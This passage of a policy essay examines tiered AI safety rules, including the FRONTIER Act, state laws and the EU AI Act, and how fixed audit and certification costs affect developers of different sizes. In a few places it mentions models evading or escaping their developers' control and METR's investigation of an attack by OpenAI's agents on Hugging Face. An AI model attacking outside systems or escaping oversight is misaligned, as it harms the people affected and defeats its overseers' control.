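# Tiered Safety Certification and Fixed Compliance Costs for AI Developers

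## What tiered safety rules for AI developers are and which ones exist

Tiered safety rules sort AI developers or their models into tiers and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. A low-tier developer may only have to publish a report when it releases a model, while a high-tier developer may have to write a safety plan, follow it, and pay outsiders every year to check that it did. The European Union enacted such rules in 2024, California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. A bill in the US Congress would create three tiers nationally.

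Much of the yearly cost of these duties does not depend on the developer's revenue. An auditor must read a safety plan, interview staff and check records, and that work does not shrink in proportion to the client's revenue. This part of the cost is the fixed compliance cost, F. The burden on each dollar of sales is F/s, where s is the developer's scale, measured by yearly revenue. If F is $2 million, a developer with $10 million in revenue pays 20 cents of every dollar it earns, which would wipe out most companies' profit, while a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.02 cents.

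When a safety check costs a small AI developer as much as a large one, the small one may close, sell itself to a bigger rival, or never start. This improves safety if the developers driven out were careless, but if they were careful and only lacked revenue, customers lose a choice and are no safer. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers from the expensive duties, which creates tiers. But a model's danger is only loosely related to the revenue of the company that trained it, so these exemptions can also free some dangerous models from those duties.

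### Disclosure, audit, certification and licensing

Tiered safety rules use several tools that people often confuse. The tools differ mainly in whether someone must approve a product before it goes on sale.

Disclosure means that the developer publishes information or files it with an agency, without needing anyone's approval. It can still delay a launch by a few days or weeks if the law requires the report by release day and the developer has not finished it. Disclosure stops a product only indirectly, when a regulator or court acts against a developer that filed nothing or filed something false.

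In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what a rule, or the developer's own published plan, commits it to do, and writes a report. A bad report can lead to fines, embarrassment or a lawsuit, but the model stays on the market in the meantime. Audits cause delay mostly by taking up staff time.

Certification goes further, because the outside body attests that a developer or product meets a standard. If the law requires a certificate before sale, a developer that is refused one cannot sell the product, and a slow certifier delays its release. If certification is voluntary, an uncertified developer can still sell but misses benefits such as legal protection or access to customers who insist on a certificate.

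Licensing is the strongest tool. The developer needs the government's permission before it may act, so its product stays off the market until an agency approves it, and the agency can later revoke that permission. The cost of waiting is mostly lost sales, which grow with the developer's size, so it is not a fixed cost like an audit fee. But a start-up with no sales yet still has to meet its payroll while it waits.

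Several recent proposals also rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models. An IVO's assessment can serve as an audit or a certificate, depending on the law.

### Assigned tiers and chosen tiers

The law assigns developers to some tiers based on revenue, spending, computing power, capability or use. Developers choose other tiers themselves, usually because the upper tier offers some advantage.

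The two arrangements give developers different incentives. Under assigned tiers, a developer below the threshold pays nothing extra, while a developer just above it pays all of F. A developer can avoid F only by changing whatever the law measures, such as by selling less, spending less, or training a smaller model. The incentive to do so is therefore strongest for companies near the threshold.

When tiers are voluntary, each developer weighs the advantages of certification against its fixed cost, F. Advantages such as extra customers or lighter liability tend to grow with sales while F does not, so one would expect large developers to join and small ones mostly to stay out. This self-selection also makes the results hard to interpret. If certified developers turn out to have fewer accidents, certification may have made them careful, or careful developers may have been the ones who signed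 up.

Some schemes combine duties set by law with choices left to the developer. The EU AI Act, for example, assigns duties to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and each developer then chooses whether to sign a code of practice to show that it complies.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill, not a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the two members split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The tiers below come from the July text.

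The bill covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It calls them frontier developers. The bill centers on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

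Every frontier developer, however small, would have two main duties. It would publish a report before or upon releasing each new or substantially modified model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk. The risk assessments in the release report are those a developer carries out under its safety framework, which only larger developers must have. On a plain reading, then, a bottom-tier developer without a framework could leave that part of the report blank.

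The middle tier holds "large" frontier developers: those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. That averages out to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, so the spending test does most of the work. A large developer would have to

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security;
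- hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it follows that framework;
- send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models;
- register, renew the registration every year, and pay a fee.

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months is "very large" and would also have to retain an IVO. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan, while the IVO assesses whether the plan and the developer's practice under it are adequate, which the bill defines as mitigating catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following an inadequate plan and still fail the IVO's assessment.

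The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. If the IVO later learns something that overturns its finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer would pay for both the yearly audit and the IVO.

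The IVO cannot block a release. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding, and violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day. Under the bill, these orders can apply to any frontier developer regardless of size, including one in the bottom tier that has never been audited.

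The disclosure requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the clause lists no grounds on which the Under Secretary could reject a complete one. Only the IVOs would need a licence in the ordinary sense. The duty to hire an IVO starts only if one with spare capacity gets a licence, so the top tier depends on a market that the bill would have to create.

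The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Trahan had released an outline but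 no full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The state laws, SB 813 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and all put a frontier developer in the upper tier if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, identifies the yearly independent audit as the main new requirement in Illinois. The auditor checks compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls. A National Law Review guide for companies (2026) lists the New York duties, which include registering with the state's Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027.

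The two guides disagree about New York's thresholds. The Skadden memo, from July, lists a test of $100 million in computing costs in addition to the compute threshold, while the National Law Review guide, from November, lists only the compute threshold. The November guide is safer to follow because it is newer.

California's SB 813 proposed a voluntary tier. Under the text that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over harm.

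The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has one set of tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and another for AI systems, based on their use. Every developer of a general-purpose model has documentation duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. For AI systems, the Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classifies others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components of some products. It sets simple transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfakes, and no specific requirements for most other systems.

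| Rule | Status | What puts a developer in the upper tier | Duties in the lower tier | Added duties in the upper tier | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Report on each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Report on each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework; registration; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | No |
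| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Report on each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; yearly disclosure statement; fees | No |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | The developer's own decision to seek certification | None | Meeting the certifying body's standard | No |
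| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Technical documentation; copyright policy; summary of training data | Model evaluations; risk mitigation; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | No |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Phasing in | A high-risk use | Transparency for some uses, nothing for most | Risk management; documentation; human oversight; conformity assessment | Conformity assessment before sale, which the developer often carries out itself |

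The Act scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the original date is unreliable for planning.

The EU's high-risk class is the exception because it does not depend on company size. A five-person company that sells software for screening job applications falls in the same class as a multinational that sells the same thing. The Act gives smaller firms some relief, but they still face a fixed compliance cost, whereas the American laws exempt companies with little revenue from almost every requirement.

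The American thresholds are also inconsistent with each other. A developer that has trained a frontier model, earns $100 million a year and spends $700 million a year on AI would have $300 million in revenue and $2.1 billion in AI spending over three years. That would make it "large" under the FRONTIER Act, so it would have to publish a framework and buy an audit. In California, New York and Illinois it would be in the lower tier, because its revenue is a fifth of the state threshold. A company that earns $600 million a year, mostly from something other than AI, and spends $300 million a year on AI would be in the states' upper tier but the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier, because its three-year AI spending is $900 million. Both companies might have trained equally capable models. Developers can also exploit such thresholds.

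### Why few of these rules require approval

Most of these rules require disclosure or audits, not approval before release. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a developer that has completed the required paperwork can release a model without prior approval. The main exception is the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which require approval from an outside body only in certain cases.

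The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems a fair argument against writing technical standards into statute, but it is a weaker argument against review before release, since a reviewer can judge a new model without a fixed rulebook.

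Licensing had prominent backers in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact either proposal.

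In June 2026, though, the US government showed that it could take models off the market without a licensing law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It did so through export controls, the laws that govern which technologies may go to foreigners. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. This amounted to licensing in practice, because Anthropic could not offer the models until the government lifted its restrictions. Unlike an ordinary licensing scheme, where developers know the threshold, standard and deadline and can budget for them, this one had no published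 threshold that a developer could use to check whether it was in the tier.

Anthropic has since circulated its own bill, whose rules would apply only to a single class of covered developer. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June policy paper behind the draft, sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A covered developer must also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer with no sales could therefore be covered if it spent enough, whereas the FRONTIER Act would put it in the bottom tier whatever it spent.

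Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The dispute is over the power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could do this, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. There would have to be a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. On that description, another suspension like the one in June, without a judge's order, would probably be unlawful.

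In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but agreed that it is weaker than the House bill. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

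A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, takes the opposite approach. Her National AI Charter Act framework would bring back something like the licensing proposed in 2023. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would form a separate tier and need approval from Congress. Because this threshold is based on market value, a company can cross it long before it has significant revenue.

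## What compliance costs and how much of it is fixed

A developer under one of these laws has seven main costs: legal work, documentation, compliance staff, model evaluations, security, an outside assessor's fee, and delay. Few companies could calculate the total. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, note that accounting standards do not require a company to list compliance costs separately unless they are material, so companies often record them under research or administration.

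Costs that do not grow with revenue count toward F, even if they grow with something else. For example, checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes more work when the model is more capable, regardless of how much the developer sells. The ratings below are rough judgements based on what the laws require.

| Cost | When the developer pays it | Grows with revenue? | Grows with capability? |
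|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | For each new law or jurisdiction, then some upkeep every year | Hardly | Hardly |
| Documentation | Once per firm for the safety framework, with a yearly review; again for each model's report | No | Somewhat |
| Compliance staff | Every year | Slowly | Somewhat |
| Evaluations and their computing | For each new or substantially modified model | No | Yes |
| Security | Every year | Slowly | Yes |
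| Assessor's fee | Every year, sometimes for each model too | Slowly | Yes |
| Delay | At each release or launch | Yes | Somewhat |

Of these costs, only delay clearly grows with revenue. The rest is mostly fixed cost, F. A developer's yearly F is roughly a + bn, where a is the cost of keeping the firm compliant for a year, b is the cost of getting one model through, and n is the number of models it releases that year. Suppose, for illustration, that a is $1 million and b is $500,000. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and one release pays $1.5 million, or 3% of its revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue and six releases pays $4 million, or 0.08%. The larger company pays more because it releases more models, but releases do not grow in proportion to revenue.

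### Costs per firm and costs per model

Documentation involves both fixed and recurring costs. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, distinguish a safety framework, which is one company's policy for all its frontier models, from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular way. A developer can reuse most of its framework from year to year, but a safety case goes out of date. The sample safety case in their paper allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tooling and a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new one.

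None of the American laws requires a safety case, but the release reports they require recur in the same way. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a substantial modification to a model triggers a new report. Releasing the model's weights or adding a feature can count as one if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

A safety argument also costs more to make for a more capable model. Buhl and colleagues explain that the developer of a weak model can use tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once the tests find such capabilities, the developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not misuse them. That is much harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably for very capable systems.

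Outside evaluations also take up the developer's staff time. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to review and approve the write-up. OpenAI can reuse the set-up guide, but it probably has to arrange the special access, update the answers and repeat the legal review for each major model.

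The compliance cost of security is harder to estimate, because a developer would pay for most of its security without any law. Its model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model, are among its most valuable property. Only the extra security that a rule requires counts as a compliance cost, and testing that the developer would have done anyway doesn't count either.

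Delay can be the largest compliance cost or almost nothing. Wu and Liu run PerceptIn, a start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles. Their earlier article, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), put the wait between having a working vehicle and launching a commercial service at eight months or more. A start-up with a payroll of $500,000 a month would spend $4 million on payroll over eight months, which is more than most audits cost. Frontier developers face no comparable wait under the American laws, because those laws don't require approval before release.

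### What a frontier audit costs

The best price estimates come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), whose *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. They call the figures loose and very uncertain, and the market is too new to have going rates to check them against.

An audit at the first level takes between a few weeks and a few months and would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system and relies mostly on the company's own statements for everything else. This can uncover dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, or obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it would miss a company that writes good documents and doesn't follow them.

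The second level would cost about $1 million or more. Over several months, the auditor gathers direct evidence and relies much less on what the company says. The auditor can catch sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and behaviour, but a company could probably still hide something deliberately.

At the third and fourth levels, auditors would have continuous access and could detect secret training runs or deliberate deception. Each level would cost several million dollars a year, but Brundage and colleagues judge the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, so nobody can buy these audits yet. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

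The first two prices are per engagement, and the others are per year. A developer that wanted a first-level audit of every major release could pay for several in a year. The paper also recommends checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and fast-changing things, such as a model's behaviour in use, continuously. So even a mature audit regime would have both per-firm and per-model costs.

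The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit looks closest to the second level, because the auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The ongoing review by an independent verification organization (IVO) seems closer to the third. Reasonable guesses are therefore $1 million a year for the audit and $5 million a year for the IVO review, although a shortage of qualified assessors could raise these prices and automation could lower them.

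Computing can be a large part of the cost. In August, METR (2026) published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for its models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That equals the cost of an entire first-level audit in the estimate above, and it doesn't include salaries. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

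The figure probably overstates the cost to OpenAI, which can run its own models for less than it charges customers. It also comes from an inquiry into a serious incident, so a routine audit might need much less. Still, an auditor that had to buy its own model access would charge the developer for it, and the charge would depend on how much there was to examine, regardless of the developer's revenue.

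### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

People arguing about the EU AI Act often say that complying costs a small company up to €400,000 and adds 17% to the cost of AI. Both figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study estimated the costs of the proposed Act by working out how much time each new duty would take.

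The €400,000 figure first appeared in a July 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF (2021), which opposed the Act. The report gave it as the possible cost to a small business of one high-risk product. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study had put the cost of setting up a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center had probably added one year's maintenance to the top of the range, which makes €401,400. A Commission official also rejected the claim, according to Tech Monitor.

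The €400,000 is a high estimate of the first-year cost of a quality system for a company that has none. A company that already has one, or that is launching its second product, pays less. If upkeep starts in the first year, the same figures give a three-year total of €407,000 to €544,000. The cost is almost entirely fixed, and it is a real problem for a small firm even if the widely quoted version of the number is wrong.

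The 17% figure instead compares the yearly cost of meeting the Act's main requirements for one AI product (€29,277) with the cost of developing that product (€170,000). It applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and it applies in full only to a company that wasn't already meeting any of the requirements. The Center for Data Innovation seems to have applied it to all European spending on AI to get a total cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. The researchers at CEPS called this total grossly exaggerated. On their assumptions, it was about ten times too high, even before allowing for what companies already do.

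The 17% also can't show whether small firms bear a heavier burden, because the method assumes that costs are proportionally equal for all firms. According to the consultancy Intellera (2022), the study calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the total value of the AI market and treated certification separately, as what a company pays to get certified. People who want to show that the Act crushes small firms will therefore prefer the €400,000 to the 17%, which better suits those who want a large total for the whole economy.

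The €400,000 and 17% figures are both still in use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 and then restates it as 17%, which is correct only for a product that cost about €2.4 million to develop. The Commission's own impact assessment is a separate source. According to Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, it relied on the study but left out some categories of cost. All these estimates concern the 2021 proposal, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so none of the figures applies to a frontier developer's duties under the Act.

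### What one start-up paid

PerceptIn is the best-documented case of a small AI company's actual compliance spending. When a European city invited it to run a pilot, the company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for dealing with regulators. The city wanted a plan for reducing risk in 40 scenarios, and each technical answer led to another round of questions. Wu and Liu report that the process took 400 working days and cost $200,000.

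Compliance was no cheaper in other countries. In China the company had to invent its own testing plan, so it spent $25,000 a month on a test site, an unbudgeted $300,000 a year. In Japan it spent more than two years and $500,000 on promotion and preparation to win officials' confidence. Across its deployments, compliance cost $344,000 on average, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. The $10,000 budget covered only the European pilot, so it should be compared with the $200,000, which is twenty times as much.

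I would not generalise from the size of these numbers.

Both authors are PerceptIn executives, self-driving vehicles raise dangers that a chatbot does not, and counting a marketing campaign as a compliance cost is questionable. The pattern of costs is more useful than the amounts. PerceptIn paid again in every new place, so part of its cost grew with the number of deployments and was not strictly fixed. Most of the overrun came from the lack of a standard procedure, so a clear rule might have cost the company less.

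### A share of what?

A compliance cost in dollars means little without a comparison to something such as revenue or AI spending, and much of the disagreement about these costs comes from the choice of comparison. The FRONTIER Act's tiers illustrate this well because the bill measures both revenue and AI spending over the same 36 months. This example uses developers exactly at the tiers' floors and assumes that an audit costs $1 million a year and that heavier review brings the largest developers' total to $5 million a year.

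| Developer | Cost over 36 months | Share of revenue | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large" floor: $50 million revenue, $1 billion spending | $3 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| "Very large" floor: $5 billion revenue, $10 billion spending | $15 million | 0.3% | 0.15% |

As a share of revenue, the smaller developer's compliance burden is twenty times the larger developer's. As a share of spending it is only twice as large, and both shares are tiny. An opponent of the bill can therefore correctly quote 6%, and a supporter can correctly quote 0.3%.

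For frontier developers, it seems better to measure compliance costs against spending than against revenue. A company that takes in $50 million while spending $1 billion survives only if its investors keep paying for computing, and an extra $3 million will hardly affect their decision. This holds even if the estimate is far too low, since compliance would have to cost about $33 million a year to reach 10% of the smaller developer's spending. Revenue becomes more important later, when investors expect sales to cover the company's costs, but if a developer is still spending twenty times its revenue by then, that gap is a bigger problem than the cost of audits.

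A company already funded by its sales, such as a firm selling software to screen job applications, may have no billion-dollar backers and pays for compliance out of its profit. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost of a quality system would cut profit by 40% at an average small or medium-sized European company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. The same cost is only 4% of the company's turnover.

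Wu and Liu make a similar point with a simulation. When they triple the fixed compliance costs of a company with $2 million in revenue, from $200,000 to $600,000, its operating margin falls from 13% to minus 7%. The same increase lowers the margin of a company with ten times the revenue only from 22% to 20%. They call the larger company a tech giant, although its revenue is only $20 million. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is right, and it explains why a fixed cost is a much heavier burden for a small software firm under the EU's high-risk rules than for a frontier developer.

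### Do compliance costs fall steadily with size?

If compliance costs were all fixed and every company paid them, their share of a company's budget would fall steadily as the company grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this across the American economy and found a different pattern.

One study estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance work. It rated how closely 19,636 job tasks from a database of occupations relate to regulation, then combined the ratings with government wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34% on the study's strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance.

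The measure seems to track real changes in regulation. It rose sharply for credit card issuers after Congress restricted their fees in 2009 but stayed flat for other lenders. It fell for oil and gas producers after Congress loosened their rules in 2005, and rose again when the government tightened them after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of about that size spend a share 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest, and Trebbi and Zhang report the same figures in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*. The pattern holds within industries, within states, and for the same firm at different sizes. In job advertisements for the same occupation, mid-sized firms also ask for more compliance skills than small or large firms do.

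Trebbi and colleagues looked at three possible explanations. Large firms employ more compliance specialists, which fits the idea that they spread a fixed cost over more business. Small firms are exempt from many rules, which fits the rise before the peak. The researchers found no evidence that differences in how inspectors treat large and small firms played a sizable role.

Compliance costs do not fall steadily with size, but this is weak evidence against fixed costs, because fixed costs combined with exemptions for small companies produce the same pattern. Illinois's yearly audit, for example, starts at $500 million in revenue. If the audit costs $1 million, a developer just below that line pays nothing, one just above it pays the largest share of its revenue, 0.2%, and one with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.01%.

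The study leaves out some costs that would matter to AI developers. It counts the wages of a firm's own employees and, in one version, their equipment, but not outside auditors and lawyers, the one-time cost of learning a new rule, or sales lost to delay. In industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so leaving them out makes little difference for most firms. It would make more difference for a frontier developer legally required to hire an outside auditor. The data also exclude companies that never opened because of the cost of compliance.

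The peak at 500 employees also doesn't carry over to AI. A frontier developer can have a few hundred employees and a billion-dollar computing bill, so headcount is a poor measure of what it can afford. Among AI companies, the relative burden will probably be heaviest at whatever thresholds the law sets.

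## How a fixed cost decides which developers enter and survive

A developer can last only if its sales cover the costs it has to pay however little it sells. Let m be its margin, the share of each dollar of revenue left after costs that grow with sales, such as the computing that answers customers' queries. Let K be its yearly fixed costs other than compliance, such as research staff and model training. The developer earns ms a year and pays K and F out of it, so it survives if ms is at least K + F. Dividing by m gives the break-even scale:

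s ≥ (K + F)/m

Suppose a developer has K = $1 million and a margin of 10%. With no rule, F is zero and the developer needs $10 million a year in revenue to break even. If a law makes every developer get certified at a cost of $2 million a year, and margins rise to 12%, break-even revenue becomes $3 million divided by 0.12, which is $25 million. If certification costs $5 million a year instead, break-even revenue is $50 million.

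| Yearly F | Break-even scale if the margin stays at 10% | Break-even scale if the margin rises to 12% | Most equal-sized firms a $500 million market can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | (no rule, so no rise) | 50 |
| $2 million | $30 million | $25 million | 20 |
| $5 million | $60 million | $50 million | 10 |

The last column uses the 12% margin wherever there is a rule. The higher margin helps, but it is still far too low for the smallest firms. A developer with $10 million in revenue would need a 30% margin to pay for a $2 million certificate.

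At a constant margin, a rule with a fixed compliance cost of F raises a developer's break-even scale by the fraction F/K, where K is the developer's other fixed costs. A rule that costs $2 million triples the break-even scale of a developer with $1 million in other fixed costs, and raises that of a developer with $1 billion in other fixed costs by 0.2%.

Start-ups usually lose money for years, so they don't have to meet this condition right away, but their investors have to believe that they eventually will. The rule makes that harder to believe, because the company now has to reach $25 million instead of $10 million. It also uses up the company's cash sooner. A start-up with $6 million in the bank that loses $2 million a year has three years to find customers. If it also has to pay $2 million a year for certification, it has 18 months.

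### Why margins rise, and who pays

Margins may rise for two reasons. The first is that customers pay for assurance. A hospital can't easily check whether a model is safe, so it may pay more for one that a competent outsider has checked, or buy one when it would otherwise have bought none.

The second explanation for a higher margin is that rivals leave, which lets the survivors charge more. If a product costs 90 cents to supply and sells for a dollar, a price rise of only about 2.3% takes the margin from 10% to 12%. Customers are worse off in this case, because they pay more for the same product and have fewer sellers to choose from. An observer who sees only the higher margin can't tell which explanation is right.

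When a firm closes, the remaining firms pick up customers, and their sales and margins grow. Firms stop leaving once the survivors earn enough to cover the new compliance cost, so the market ends up with fewer, larger firms. Whether those firms take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors is a separate question.

### Why a large company may want a rule that costs it money

Some companies ask for regulation because it can raise their profits. Under the $2 million rule with a 12% margin, a developer with $20 million in revenue goes from a $1 million profit to a $600,000 loss. One with $100 million in revenue makes $9 million with or without the rule. One with $1 billion pays the $2 million, but its profit rises from $99 million to $117 million, before counting any customers it gains from firms that closed.

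R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* applies the economic concept of raising rivals' costs to AI. One of its examples is large cryptocurrency exchanges, which built compliance systems and then lobbied for federal licensing that would require such systems. The other is OpenAI, which asked Congress for AI licensing in 2023.

Lobbying alone doesn't show a company's motive, because a company that sincerely thought its technology was dangerous would ask for the same law. R Street accepts that a firm can want both safety and an advantage.

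Raising rivals' costs also works only if the rule reaches the smaller rivals and customers cannot switch to a supplier it doesn't cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act does badly on the first condition because, as the newsletter amuse on X notes, only developers in the bill's top tier would have to hire a licensed assessor. The newsletter relays a September report in the *Washington Examiner* that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill. It warns that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delay and paperwork while a lab of 12 engineers cannot, but OpenAI would be paying for a review that such a lab would not need.

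OpenAI may have a simpler reason to support the bill, since the July text would stop states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. A large company lobbying to lower the thresholds or remove the exemptions would be better evidence for the theory that companies support regulation to raise their rivals' costs.

Free models weaken the second condition. If certified sellers raise their prices, some customers will download a model and run it themselves, which limits how far margins can rise.

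### What happened to apps under Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on these effects comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in April 2016 and began enforcing on 25 May 2018. It governs how companies anywhere in the world handle the personal data of EU residents. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The GDPR covers very small firms as well as very large ones, so it resembles the certification example more closely than the American AI laws do.

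*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. In its model, which resembles the break-even formula, a developer launches an app if it expects the revenue to exceed the fixed cost of making it. GDPR raised that cost and reduced the revenue.

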